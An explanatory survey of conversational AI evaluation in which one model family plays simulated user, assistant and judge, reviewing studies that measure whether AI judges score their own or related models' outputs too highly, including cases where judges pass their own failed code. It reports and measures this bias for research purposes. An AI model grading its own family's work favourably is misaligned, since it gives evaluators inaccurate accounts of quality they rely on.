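# Using one model family as simulated user, assistant and judge in conversational evaluation

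## What does it mean for one model family to fill all three roles?

Conversational evaluation measures how well an AI system handles a dialogue over several turns, such as tutoring a student or changing a flight booking. People can talk to the system and then rate it, but this is slow and costs money, so researchers and companies now often use large language models for both jobs. One model, the simulated user, plays the person asking for help. A second, the assistant, is the system under test. A third, the judge, reads the conversation and grades the assistant.

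A model family is a set of models from one developer that share a lineage, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT or Google's Gemini models. If the simulated user, the assistant and the judge all come from one family, the evaluation is a single-family loop, and its score may reflect what the models have in common as well as how good the assistant is.

*MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests language models as therapists, includes one case of a single family filling all three roles. Claude Haiku 4.5 plays the patient in 50 sessions per model, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades each session on five criteria from 1 to 6. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is also one of the twelve models tested. It came third with an average of 3.68, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro at 3.83 and Z.ai's GLM-4.6 at 3.76. That ranking is hard to interpret, because using Claude models as patient and judge may have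 raised Sonnet's place, lowered it or had no effect. The other eleven models are from other families, so only Sonnet's result has this overlap. *Enjoy Your Talk* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls the use of one family in all three roles "a common pattern" but gives no count.

### From self-play to agent benchmarks

Researchers automated the user well before they automated the judge. In *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent*, Maiorano (2026) divides user simulators into three generations. The first were rule-based programs that worked through an agenda of requests. They took few resources to run and were repeatable, but they failed in open-ended conversation. The second were neural networks that learned user behaviour from recorded dialogues, and the third are language models instructed to play a persona.

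*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) cites work from 2019 in which Asma Ghandeharioun and colleagues evaluated casual chat through self-play, where a system talks to itself as both user and assistant. Other tests of the period gave a system the opening of a human conversation and scored only its next reply. MT-Bench, in 2023, added a language model as judge but still gave the assistant user messages written in advance.

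In 2024, simulated users began to appear in tests of agents, which are assistants that act through software tools. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 play the customers of an online shop and an airline. Its successor, τ²-bench, lets the customer use tools too, and *MUA-RL* (2025) notes that this resembles technical support, where both sides act. The conversations have also grown longer. According to a comparison in *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), τ-bench has roughly 30 to 50 turns and 28 tools, while the newer benchmark has up to 164 turns and 173 tools. *T1-Bench* (2026) runs its simulated customers without human involvement. In the multi-turn tasks of *Claw-Eval* (2026), a Claude model is both simulated user and judge, so one model family fills all three roles whenever the assistant is also a Claude model.

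### One conversation, step by step

Suppose the task is to write a thank-you letter, as in one of SimulatorArena's published examples. Dou and colleagues write $\pi_u$ for the simulated user, $\pi_a$ for the assistant and $\pi_r$ for the rater (the judge). Before the first turn, the simulated user receives private information $I_u$, which says that a colleague covered the user's work after a tornado damaged the user's home. It also receives a message style $S_u$, which covers traits such as message length and how it gives feedback. It is prompted to share its facts gradually, as a person would. The assistant has its own information, $I_a$, and sees none of what the simulated user receives.

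At turn $t$ the two models write in order:

$$y_u^t \sim \pi_u(\cdot \mid H_{t-1}, I_u, S_u)$$

$$y_a^t \sim \pi_a(\cdot \mid H_{t-1}, y_u^t, I_a)$$

Here $y_u^t$ is the user's message, $y_a^t$ is the assistant's reply, and $H_{t-1}$ is everything the two have written so far. The tilde marks a random draw, so a second run of the same task can go differently. The assistant's formula does not contain $I_u$, so the assistant has to get the user's information from the conversation. Dou and colleagues consider this asymmetry essential, because an assistant that knew everything could write the letter at once and there would be no conversation to test. In the example, the simulated user first asks for something "heartfelt but casual". At the second turn it adds that the colleague also worked a weekend event and that the letter should offer dinner in return. It spends four more turns on refinements.

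In some benchmarks, the simulated user helps decide when the conversation ends. The SimulatorArena prompts instruct it to output "terminate conversation" when it is satisfied or when the exchange is repeating itself. In Gong and colleagues' EYT-Bench, the dialogue stops once the simulated user has reported its goal as achieved two turns in a row, or after ten turns. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) instead fixes the length at five turns. A simulated user that decides when to stop also determines how much of the assistant's work the judge sees, and one that is easily satisfied will end a weak conversation before the weakness shows.

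After the last turn $T$, the judge reads the full history $H_T$, or an outcome extracted from it, and gives a rating from 1 to 10. In the letter example, the judge gives two ratings. One is for how the assistant handled the conversation. For this rating the judge sees only the transcript, not $I_u$, so it cannot tell whether the simulated user forgot to mention the dinner. The other is for how well the finished letter matches the user's preferences.

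*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy* gives the simulated user the benchmark's full method and a plan for escalating pressure, while the assistant sees an ordinary chat and is not told that it is being tested. A separate judge then assigns one of four verdicts to the assistant's last reply.

### Scores from a program and scores from a judge

A benchmark can do without the judge if the task leaves a checkable trace. In one τ-bench task the simulated customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only one of these is possible, the customer prefers whatever saves more money, and wants to hear both amounts. Yao and colleagues wrote such instructions so that the shop's policy leaves exactly one correct result, here the return of the bottle. When the conversation ends, a program computes

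$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

where $r_{\text{action}}$ is 1 if the final database is identical to the reference database and 0 otherwise, and $r_{\text{output}}$ is 1 if the assistant's replies contain the required information, in this case the strings "54.04" and "41.64". A failure on either count gives zero. No model reads the transcript and forms an opinion of it, so there is no judge whose favouritism could enter the score.

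Yao and colleagues concede that a reward of 1 may be necessary but not sufficient for success. For example, an assistant that processes a return without asking the customer to confirm breaks the policy but still passes. The method also requires tasks with a single correct outcome, so it suits retail customer service but not therapy sessions.

Scoring with a program also doesn't remove the simulated user's effect on the result. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the assistant on all 115 τ-bench retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. Averaged over three runs, the success rate was 67.8% with GPT-4o as the customer, 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o did not do best with itself as the customer, so the experiment offers no support for family favouritism. The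 score still varied by almost nine points with the same assistant and scoring rule, although Seshadri and colleagues note that newer models may have been trained on the τ-bench tasks.

Some scores are harder to classify. EYT-Bench reports a completion rate that Gong and colleagues describe as the open-domain counterpart of τ-bench's database check, but a language model decides whether the user reached the goal, so the rate can have any bias a judge can have. SimulatorArena has a language model compare a student's final answer with the correct one. That model is formally a judge too, but its preferences can have little effect on the score because it is given a reference answer.

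### Three overlaps, three places to go wrong

The best-known worry is about using one family as both assistant and judge. A judge may score its own output higher than the quality warrants (self-preference), or do the same for other models in its family (family preference), though measurements of both are inconsistent. Even without favouritism, a judge may miss a mistake that it would have made itself.

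If the simulated user and the assistant come from the same family, the damage happens during the conversation, before any scoring. The assistant might guess a preference the user hasn't stated because it would have produced the same preference if it were playing the user, and the simulated user might accept a suggestion because it would have made the same one. Some simulated users are pliable. The psychologists who annotated MindEval sessions found that the simulated patients opened up quickly and took advice right away, and in τ-bench a simulated customer accepted the assistant's choice of lamp without checking its features. Neither observation shows that a shared family is the cause, since these users may be just as pliable with unrelated assistants. A shared family could also make the conversation go worse, if both models have a misunderstanding that an unrelated model would have cleared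 up. When a program does the scoring, the overlap between user and assistant is the only one left.

The simulated user can affect the judge's scores because the judge reads what the user wrote. The SimulatorArena prompts instruct the judge to use the user's feedback and questions to gauge how helpful the assistant was. Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated users were more polite than human users and asked more questions. A judge with the same habits may treat the politeness as evidence that the assistant helped, where a human reader would discount it. This would raise every assistant's score without changing the ranking, unless simulated users thank some assistants more than others.

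When one model family fills all three roles, these effects can occur together and may add up or cancel out. Regrading old transcripts with a new judge will not separate them because, as *Claw-Eval* points out, the simulated user's behaviour is already fixed in the transcript.

### Same model, same family, linked families

Using "one family" can mean using the same model in several roles or using related models. When SimulatorArena tests GPT-4o as a mathematics tutor, the November 2024 version is both tutor and judge, while the May 2024 version plays the student. The three highest ratings for tutoring went to GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Favouritism by the judge could explain this pattern, but so could good tutoring, since human users had also rated GPT-4o highest among the nine tutors they tried.

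Using the same model in two roles can have a different effect from using two models of the same family. In EYT-Bench, the simulated user, Gemini 3.1 Pro, labels its own messages with an emotion, and each assistant has to guess the label. With one of the two sets of personas, Gemini 3.1 Pro guessed 42.2% of its own labels correctly, compared with 19.8% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 17.9% for Gemini 3 Flash. Being from the same family as the simulated user gave Flash no visible advantage. Being the same model may have helped Pro, but Pro is also more capable than Flash and might have guessed another model's labels better too.

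It is less clear where a family ends. Google also publishes the open-weight Gemma models, and whether they belong to the same family as Gemini depends on how much training they share, which outsiders can seldom establish. Models from different developers can also be related. If one company trains its model on text written by another company's model, the first model may pick up the second's habits of phrasing and judgement, but any rule that defines families by developer would treat the two as unrelated.

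A model family can also be used to prepare the evaluation materials. GPT-5 Chat wrote the patients' life stories in MindEval, and GPT-4o extracted SimulatorArena's user profiles from real conversations. Yao and colleagues refined their customer instructions by watching a GPT-4 Turbo assistant attempt the tasks, and they acknowledge an implicit bias from doing so.

### Why teams accept the overlap

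Evaluators use models in general because they are cheaper than people. Dou and colleagues paid 5.33 dollars for a human tutoring conversation and 9 cents for a simulated one. Maiorano, who tests a commercial chat system, estimates that a full run of his goal-directed simulator costs 17 cents, which is 6,272 times cheaper than human evaluation and lets him run it daily. Any model family would bring savings on that scale, but a single family is also convenient because it requires only one contract, one bill and one set of data-protection terms, and offers a range of sizes from which to fill each role. In another part of Maiorano's test suite, the small Gemini 2.5 Flash generates the follow-up questions and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro grades the conversations. Pombal and colleagues say they chose Haiku as the patient for its cost, speed and ease of use.

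Choosing the best model for each role can also put one family in several roles. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) uses Claude Sonnet 5 as its simulated user, chosen after five experts rated the realism of six candidates over ten scenarios without knowing which model was which. Any Claude assistant tested on that benchmark will therefore talk to a simulated user from its own family. Dou and colleagues compared five models as judges and five as simulated users, and GPT-4o agreed best with human ratings in both roles for tutoring. Each choice is sensible by itself, and the overlap can arise without anyone intending it. For document writing, Gemini 2.0 Flash was the better simulated user, so the same selection method did not produce the overlap.

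Researchers who intend to keep the three roles in separate families do not always do so. Gong and colleagues require the simulated user, the assistant and the judge to come from different families, but they use Gemini 3.1 Pro as both simulated user and judge, and two of their seventeen assistants are Gemini models. They argue that the simulated user's prompt contains the persona but not the grading criteria, and they repeat the grading with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is also one of the seventeen assistants.

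## Do judges score their own family higher than its work deserves?

When a Qwen judge prefers an answer from a Qwen model, the answer may be better, so counting how often a judge picks its own family does not measure favouritism. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) gives the extreme case of a strong model that compares its own answers with a much weaker model's and may be right to choose its own every time.

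In *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B answered the same open-ended instructions, and each then judged the pairs of answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen 52.3% of the wins, the Llama judge gave it 50.0%, and a panel of three other models gave it 54.5%. By the panel's standard, the Qwen judge slightly underrated its own answers, although a comparison with the Llama judge alone would suggest mild favouritism. The panel is an imperfect standard, since it agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 pairs in a separate check.

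Leniency causes a similar confusion, because a judge that gives everyone high marks also gives its own family high marks. In *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how models support people in crisis, Llama 4 Maverick was the most lenient of three judges and appeared to overrate itself by a wide margin. That margin disappeared after the analysis corrected for Maverick's general leniency, and Maverick had ranked itself last of 25 models. A usable measure of family bias therefore has to correct for both the quality of the candidate (the model whose answers the judge grades) and the leniency of the judge.

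### Comparing judges on the same answers

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, work out such a measure for judges that compare answers in pairs. They used four families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, and 194 English prompts. Four candidate families make six pairs, and one judge from each family compared every pair in both orders, which gives

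$$194 \times 6 \times 2 \times 4 = 9{,}312$$

judgments. According to Awuni and colleagues, no judge graded its own output, so any excess is family preference rather than self-preference.

A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, averaged over the two orders. Let $P(j,c)$ be the average that judge family $j$ gives candidate family $c$. Awuni and colleagues split it into four parts:

$$P(j,c) = \mu + a_j + b_c + \gamma_{jc}$$

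Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $a_j$ is the judge effect (leniency), $b_c$ is the candidate effect (how highly the judges rate the family on average), and $\gamma_{jc}$ is the interaction, the part of this judge's score for this candidate that the other three terms don't explain. The candidate effects sum to zero, and so do the interactions along every row and column of the table of judges and candidates. Each comparison awards exactly one point in total, so every judge's average is 0.5 however lenient it is. This fixes $\mu$ at 0.5 and every judge effect at zero.

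The natural way to look for favouritism in family $f$ is to stay within one judge's row and compare what it gives its own family with what it gives the other three:

$$P(f,f) - \tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{c \neq f} P(f,c) = \tfrac{4}{3}\,(b_f + \gamma_{ff})$$

The factor of 4/3 appears because the effects sum to zero, so the other three average minus one third of the family's own. The trouble is the term $b_f$. A strong family makes its judge look biased and a weak family makes its judge look fair. The remedy is to stay within one column, which means keeping the candidate and changing the judge:

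$$P(f,f) - \tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{j \neq f} P(j,f) = \tfrac{4}{3}\,\gamma_{ff}$$

Now the candidate effect cancels, because all four judges looked at the same answers.

The two comparisons give different results for both Qwen and Yi. The Qwen judge gave Qwen 0.620 and the other candidates 0.460 on average, a difference of 0.160. But the other three judges also gave Qwen a high score, 0.544, so the Qwen judge scored it only 0.076 higher than they did. The Yi judge also scored Yi 0.076 higher than the other judges did, 0.497 against 0.421. Its own scores don't show this increase, because it gave the other candidates 0.501, a difference of −0.004.

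Double-centring gives the same interaction by subtracting the row mean and the column mean from a cell, then adding back the overall mean. Qwen's column averages 0.563, so its interaction is 0.620 − 0.500 − 0.563 + 0.500 = 0.057, and multiplying that by 4/3 gives 0.076 again. The results for all four families follow, with the within-row differences calculated from rounded averages.

| Family | From its own judge | From the other judges | Difference within the row | Corrected lift | 95% interval |
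|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.057 | 0.084 | 0.056 to 0.111 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | −0.004 | 0.076 | 0.050 to 0.103 |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.160 | 0.076 | 0.050 to 0.102 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.056 | 0.034 | 0.007 to 0.060 |

Every family scores higher with its own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points and by 6.7 on average. The uncorrected differences had a correlation of 0.95 with the families' overall strength.

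The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. In 72 variants of the analysis, the average lift was always positive but ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points, and leaving out the Qwen judge cut the main estimate from 6.7 to 3.7 points. The judges also changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs when the answers swapped places. Awuni and colleagues count these reversals as ties, which removes the effect of position but also hides any family preference in those pairs.

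A lift is relative to the other judges, so it can be the same whether the Gemma judge overrates Gemma or the three other judges underrate it. It cannot be computed for a benchmark with only one judge.

### Is the family's own judge wrong?

Even after the correction, a Gemma judge might score Gemma's answers higher because they have real merits that the other judges miss. To test this, Awuni and colleagues had three researchers in language processing label 400 pairs without knowing which model had written what. They dropped one annotator, who had failed criteria set in advance, and the remaining two agreed on 266 pairs. They had verdicts from all four judges for 248 of these, and ran a regression on that subset. If quality explained the lifts, adding the human verdict should have reduced the same-family coefficient, but it went from 0.370 to 0.382.

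This check is weaker than it looks because all four judges graded each of the 248 pairs, so each answer has the same human label whether or not the judge is from its family. The label can therefore hardly explain a difference between same-family and other-family scores, and the coefficient would have stayed about the same even if the family's own judge had been right every time. A better test would count how often the human annotators agree with a judge when it backs its own family against the other three, but Awuni and colleagues do not report that count.

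*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of judges in seven languages, also uses human labels. It measures how much more a judge prefers a related model than human annotators do, then subtracts the same excess for six unrelated judges. The result is positive for most pairs of judge and related model. But if all the judges grade the same comparisons, the human term cancels in the subtraction, leaving only the difference between the related judge's preference and the unrelated judges' preferences. The result therefore supports the finding that judges favor related models, but doesn't settle whether those models deserve it.

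### Tasks with a known answer

Mathematics and programming problems allow a direct test, because a program can check which answer is correct. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had eleven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compare their own answers with those of seven other models. They then looked only at cases where exactly one of the two answers was correct. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, that answer was correct 96.57% of the time. The figure for the strongest Llama judge was 95.16%, so most of the self-preference of these two models was deserved.

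But when Qwen2.5-72B had the wrong answer and the other model had the right one, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because Qwen2.5-72B is seldom the one in error. Suppose exactly one of the two models is right in each of 100 cases. Qwen2.5-72B is right in 96 of them and chooses its own answer in all 96, as well as in three of the other four. Then 97% of its votes for itself are correct, but it has still chosen the wrong answer in three of the four cases where the other model was right. A strong model's high marks for itself are thus mostly accurate on average but least reliable on its mistakes, which are what an evaluation is supposed to find.

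The 86% may reflect repeated mistakes rather than favouritism. A model that gets a problem wrong may make the same mistake when it judges, and would then accept that wrong answer from any model. Telling the two apart requires knowing how the same judge treats the failures of unrelated models.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, add that comparison. They study rubric grading, in which the judge sees a single answer and decides for each criterion whether the answer meets it. Their overestimation rate $O(J,G)$ is the share of the criteria model $G$ failed that judge $J$ marks as met. The measure of bias is a ratio:

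$$R(J) = \frac{O(J,J)}{\text{mean of } O(J,G) \text{ over models } G \text{ from other families}}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the judge misses its own failures as often as it misses those of unrelated models. General leniency raises both the numerator and the denominator, so its effect largely cancels out. In a second version of the ratio, the numerator is how often the judge misses the failures of related models instead of its own.

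Twelve models from five families served as both judges and candidates, and the effect appeared even with objective criteria. On IFEval, whose criteria are simple instructions such as avoiding commas, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly above it. The ratios were much larger on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark where the judge decides whether a piece of code passes a given test. They were 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 5.97 for the open-weight gpt-oss-120B and 20.15 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was also about 12 times as likely to pass the failures of gpt-oss-120B as those of unrelated models.

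### How a ratio of 20 fits with 97% accuracy

GPT-5 was nevertheless the most accurate of the twelve judges on LiveCodeBench, with 97% of its verdicts correct, because it had few failures of its own to misjudge and rarely passed those of other families. Its own code failed 337 of 5,685 tests, and as judge it passed 128 of those failures, or 38.0%. For models from other families, it passed an average of 1.88% of failures, so the ratio of the two rates is about 20.

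Accuracy, by contrast, counts all verdicts on all twelve models, about 68,000 in total. The 128 mistaken passes are 0.2% of these, so avoiding all of them would hardly have changed GPT-5's accuracy. The ratio is so high partly because GPT-5 is very good at catching other models' failures, which makes the denominator tiny. Gemma 3 12B is nearly impartial but misses most failures. It passed 59.7% of its own and 61.5% of other models', a ratio of 0.97.

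A ratio of 20 also does not have to mean a large change in the score. Passing 128 failed tests out of 5,685 raises GPT-5's result by 2.3 points at most, though that could still change the order of models with close scores at the top of a ranking.

Some of the excess may come from difficulty, because strong models make subtler mistakes that any judge would find harder to catch. To allow for this, Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5's verdicts only on tests that both GPT-5 and one rival had failed. The ratio fell to 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.3 against Qwen 3 235B, each based on fewer than 250 tests. Difficulty therefore accounts for only part of the 20. The comparison doesn't show whether GPT-5 recognises and favours its own code or repeats the reasoning that produced the bug.

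### Health conversations

The results on HealthBench are closer to conversational evaluation. Its rubrics cover answers to medical questions, including their tone, and no program can check them. Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five judges, one from each family, as the reference. They calculated how far each judge's score for each model was from the reference, after subtracting the judge's average error.

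Gemma 3 4B overrated itself by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale, and GPT-5 overrated itself by 4.6. Gemma 3 4B was also among the least accurate judges, and the two larger Gemma models slightly underrated themselves, so its result is weak evidence of how the Gemma family as a whole rates itself.

The size of GPT-5's bonus depends heavily on which judges it is compared with. The other eleven judges scored GPT-5 an average of 4.5 points too low, so a column comparison of the kind Awuni and colleagues propose would double its bonus to about 9 points. Most of that increase comes from weak judges that failed to recognise good answers, such as Gemma 3 4B, which scored GPT-5 12.5 points too low. The two Claude judges scored GPT-5 slightly too high, and compared with them its bonus is only about 3 points. Comparing judges on the same answers removes the effect of the candidate's quality but adds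 the errors of the other judges.

Five of the twelve judges had ratios below 1 on HealthBench, which means they passed a smaller share of their own failures than of unrelated models' failures. Llama 4 Maverick passed 17.0% of its own failures and 24.1% of the others', a ratio of 0.71 (95% interval 0.69 to 0.73). The ratio was 0.80 for Llama 4 Scout and 0.90 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Maverick had a vote in the reference, but rebuilding the reference without the Llama family left its ratio at 0.70. Removing gpt-oss-120B's own family from the reference raised its ratio from 1.00 to 1.26, so a reference that includes the judge's family can hide that family's bias.

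Judges' tendency to overrate themselves also varied by type of criterion. In a regression on part of the data, it was strongest on criteria about communication, where the odds were 6.5 times those for untagged criteria. The estimate is rough, with an interval from about 1.1 to 38. If it holds, this bias is a particular problem for conversational benchmarks, which grade communication more than anything else.

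### Human scores as the yardstick

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had people score the answers instead of relying on other judges. Nine models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 prompts, and three trained annotators scored every answer on up to six dimensions such as helpfulness and completeness. The same nine models then judged all the answers. The regression for the score $\tilde S$ that judge $j$ gives model $m$ is, in slightly shortened form,

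$$\tilde S = \alpha + \delta_j + \beta_j S + \gamma_j\,[m = j] + \lambda_{F(j)}\,[m \text{ is a relative of } j] + \epsilon$$

where $S$ is the human score, $\delta_j$ is the judge's leniency and $\beta_j$ is how closely the judge follows the human annotators. The brackets equal 1 when the condition inside is true and 0 otherwise. So $\gamma_j$ is the bonus a judge gives itself, and $\lambda_{F(j)}$ the bonus it gives others in its family, at the same human score.

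The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored themselves higher than human annotators' ratings would predict, while two older Claude models showed almost no such bias. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their own family. Llama and Mistral judges did not, and Llama 3 8B scored itself lower than the human ratings would predict, mostly on faithfulness to a source text. The self-preference was small, at about 0.02, but the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o was also only 0.02.

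The equation has no separate term for how good each model is, so it adjusts for quality only through the human score. If the annotators miss some real differences in quality, strong models will appear to overrate themselves and weak models to underrate themselves. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that noisy human ratings can inflate their estimates. The bonus for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the penalty for Llama 3 8B are roughly what this error would produce. It cannot explain all of the results, because GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, also gave itself a bonus. The main results also held when judges from an unrelated family supplied the reference scores.

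### Studies that found no favouritism

*VirtualCrime* (2026) tests how well models carry out crimes in a simulated world. Four judges each scored eight models playing the attacker, and in five of the 32 pairs the judge and the attacker came from the same provider. For each pair, the analysis calculates how far the judge's score for the attacker is above or below that judge's average, then subtracts the mean of the same figure for the other three judges. Doubao-1.6, for example, scored its own attacker 3.3 points above its average, while the other judges scored that attacker 4.9, 3.1 and 4.2 points above theirs, a mean of 4.1. The difference is −0.8, so the Doubao judge rated its own model lower, relative to its average, than the other judges did.

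All five same-provider results fell within the range of the 27 unrelated pairs. That rules out an exceptional bonus, but not a moderate one. The two most extreme unrelated pairs set the range, so every result might still have fallen inside it even if all five judges had raised their relatives' scores by a few points. The average of the five would be a more sensitive test.

In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), Islam, Okuyama and colleagues measure whether models that reason about images give in when a user insists on a wrong answer. The judges are GPT-5.4-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with Gemini 3 Flash Preview breaking ties. All three are also among the five models tested. Islam and colleagues found that the panel did not systematically favor its own model families. Their task leaves a judge less room for taste than most, because the judge sees the correct answer, the model's original reasoning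 and its reasoning under pressure, and has to decide whether the model gave in. One of the two labels records only whether the final answer changed to the one the user had pushed.

*DistressBench* gives a more informative null result because it grades the quality of emotional support, where a preference for familiar style could easily affect scores. With judge and candidate effects removed, the own-family residuals were +0.012 for Claude Opus 4.8, −0.009 for Llama 4 Maverick and −0.004 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three were smaller than the typical scatter of 0.016, and the largest residual for an unrelated pair was 0.058.

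*Remembered as Brief* (2026) even points slightly towards judges scoring their own family lower. It checks whether assistants that remember a user's wish for short answers leave out critical information. GPT-5.6 Luna found 62% of the critical items in answers from GPT-6 Luna, a model from its own family, whereas a Qwen judge found 82%. The GPT judge was stricter with every model, but the gap was 20 points for GPT-6 Luna and 12 to 18 points for the others. With only two judges, the comparison cannot show whether the GPT judge was unusually strict with GPT-6 Luna or the Qwen judge was unusually lenient.

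### Model generation, task or sample size?

The evidence is mixed on whether newer judges still favor their own family. The two studies with the clearest positive results used older judges. Awuni and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 and its contemporaries, and Pombal and colleagues used GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. Most of the null results come from more recent judges. However, *CAREBench* (2026), which tests responses to child-safety risks, found that three recent judges, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, were, taken together, modestly less likely to call a response from their own family unacceptable. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no such leniency in *DistressBench*.

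*K-Bench* (2026), which uses real requests from scientists, found a marked self-preference in GPT-5.6 Sol and almost none in Grok 4.5. GPT-5.6 Sol also ranked GPT-5.6 Luna second of nine models, while both other judges ranked it fourth. Luna had shown no favouritism as a judge in *Remembered as Brief*. Sol and Luna share a developer and generation but gave opposite results on different tasks, so age is a poor explanation for the difference.

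This bias does not simply rise or fall with model size either. Chen, Wang and colleagues found that the gap between a judge's verdicts and those of their reference panel was 21.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.4 for Llama-3.1-70B. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that stronger models were more attached to their own wrong answers. The two findings are compatible because the first covers all answers and the second covers only those the judge itself got wrong.

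The type of task explains more. The best evidence is from Pombal and colleagues, who gave the same judges different tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a ratio of 1.71 on LiveCodeBench and 0.90 on HealthBench, and Llama 4 Maverick's fell from 1.34 to 0.71. The reference also changed, from program tests to a vote among judges, so the task may not explain the whole difference. The judging format matters too. On IFEval, Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference when judges compared two answers than when they graded one at a time. This fits the lifts in *Who Judges Matters*, which used pairs, and the null results, which all come from single grading. But *Re-Search* (2026), in which models question each other about research ideas, also used single ratings. Each of its judges rated its own family 0.17 to 0.33 points higher than the other judges did, although the Qwen judge still ranked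 its own family last.

Some of the disagreement comes from sample size. When Awuni and colleagues repeated the judging with smaller judges at full numerical precision, on about a third of the prompts, the average lift was almost unchanged at 6.6 points. But the interval for Qwen ran from −0.1 to 7.6 points, and the one for Llama started at zero. If the Awuni study had been this size from the start, two of its four results would have been inconclusive. On IFEval, GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 is based on 7 mistaken passes out of 32 failures, and its interval runs from 0.48 to 2.53. Many benchmarks that report no self-preference checked only a handful of related pairs, and an effect of a few points would be hard to detect with so few.

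However, small samples cannot explain the clearly negative results. Llama 4 Maverick's ratio of 0.71 on HealthBench is based on more than 25,000 failed criteria. Llama judges also had the smallest lift in *Who Judges Matters* and no family preference in *Play Favorites*, so families seem to differ. With this much variation by judge and task, subtracting a standard 6.7 points from every same-family score would overcorrect scores on some benchmarks and make others less accurate.

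## Why would a model favour text from its own family?

Family preference has four main explanations. The judge may recognise the text as its own, find it easy to predict, favour its style, or have learned its preferences from training data it shares with the model that wrote the text. These explanations overlap, since shared training data can give two models the same style, which makes each model's text easier for the other to predict. They still lead to different predictions for experiments that change one factor and keep the others fixed.

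| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Recognition | Telling the judge who wrote a text changes the score, and judges that cannot identify the author show no favouritism |
| Familiarity | Making a text less predictable without making it worse lowers its score, whoever wrote it |
| Shared style | Rewriting every answer in the same style removes the favouritism |
| Inheritance | A judge starts to favour an unrelated model once that model has trained on text from the judge's family |

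### Does the judge recognise its own writing?

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested whether GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 could recognise their own news summaries. They showed a model two summaries of an article, one its own, and asked in separate prompts which one it had written and which was better. GPT-4 picked out its own summary 73.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

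One study tested whether self-recognition causes self-preference by changing how well models recognised their own text and measuring how their preferences changed. Fine-tuning (further training) GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on summaries of 500 articles raised recognition above 90%, and self-preference rose with it roughly linearly. The judges did not favour the new summaries over the old ones (their average preference was 0.46, where 0.5 is neutral). This counts against the objection that the training had improved the summaries and the models were therefore right to prefer them.

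Any fine-tuning might have had this effect, so Panickssery and colleagues trained other copies on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels. The recognition and preference scores of these copies fell on the same line. Panickssery and colleagues take this as support for their hypothesis, but a simpler explanation is that all the tasks share a format, in which the model sees two summaries and answers "1" or "2". A model trained to pick the longer summary may keep doing so whatever the question, and its recognition and preference scores would then move together without either causing the other. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not fully establish causation.

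They also labelled each summary with its source. When they swapped the labels, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 preferred the summary falsely labelled as their own, but only on one of the two news datasets. Llama 2 showed no clear effect.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied labels without any model-written text. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story constraints from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The same ten models then graded all 300 selections on a seven-point scale. A simple classifier could identify the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance, so the models' choices were distinctive even though they all chose from the same sentences.

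When the judges did not know who had made a selection, seven of the ten still scored their own selections higher on average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. After correcting for each judge's leniency and the quality of each model's selections, the average bonus judges gave their own selections was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when Chae and colleagues left out two judges that gave almost everything one of two adjacent scores. Because the result depends so much on this exclusion, they also ran an analysis with all ten judges in which the bonus could differ from judge to judge. They found no significant bonus on average, although the judges varied widely.

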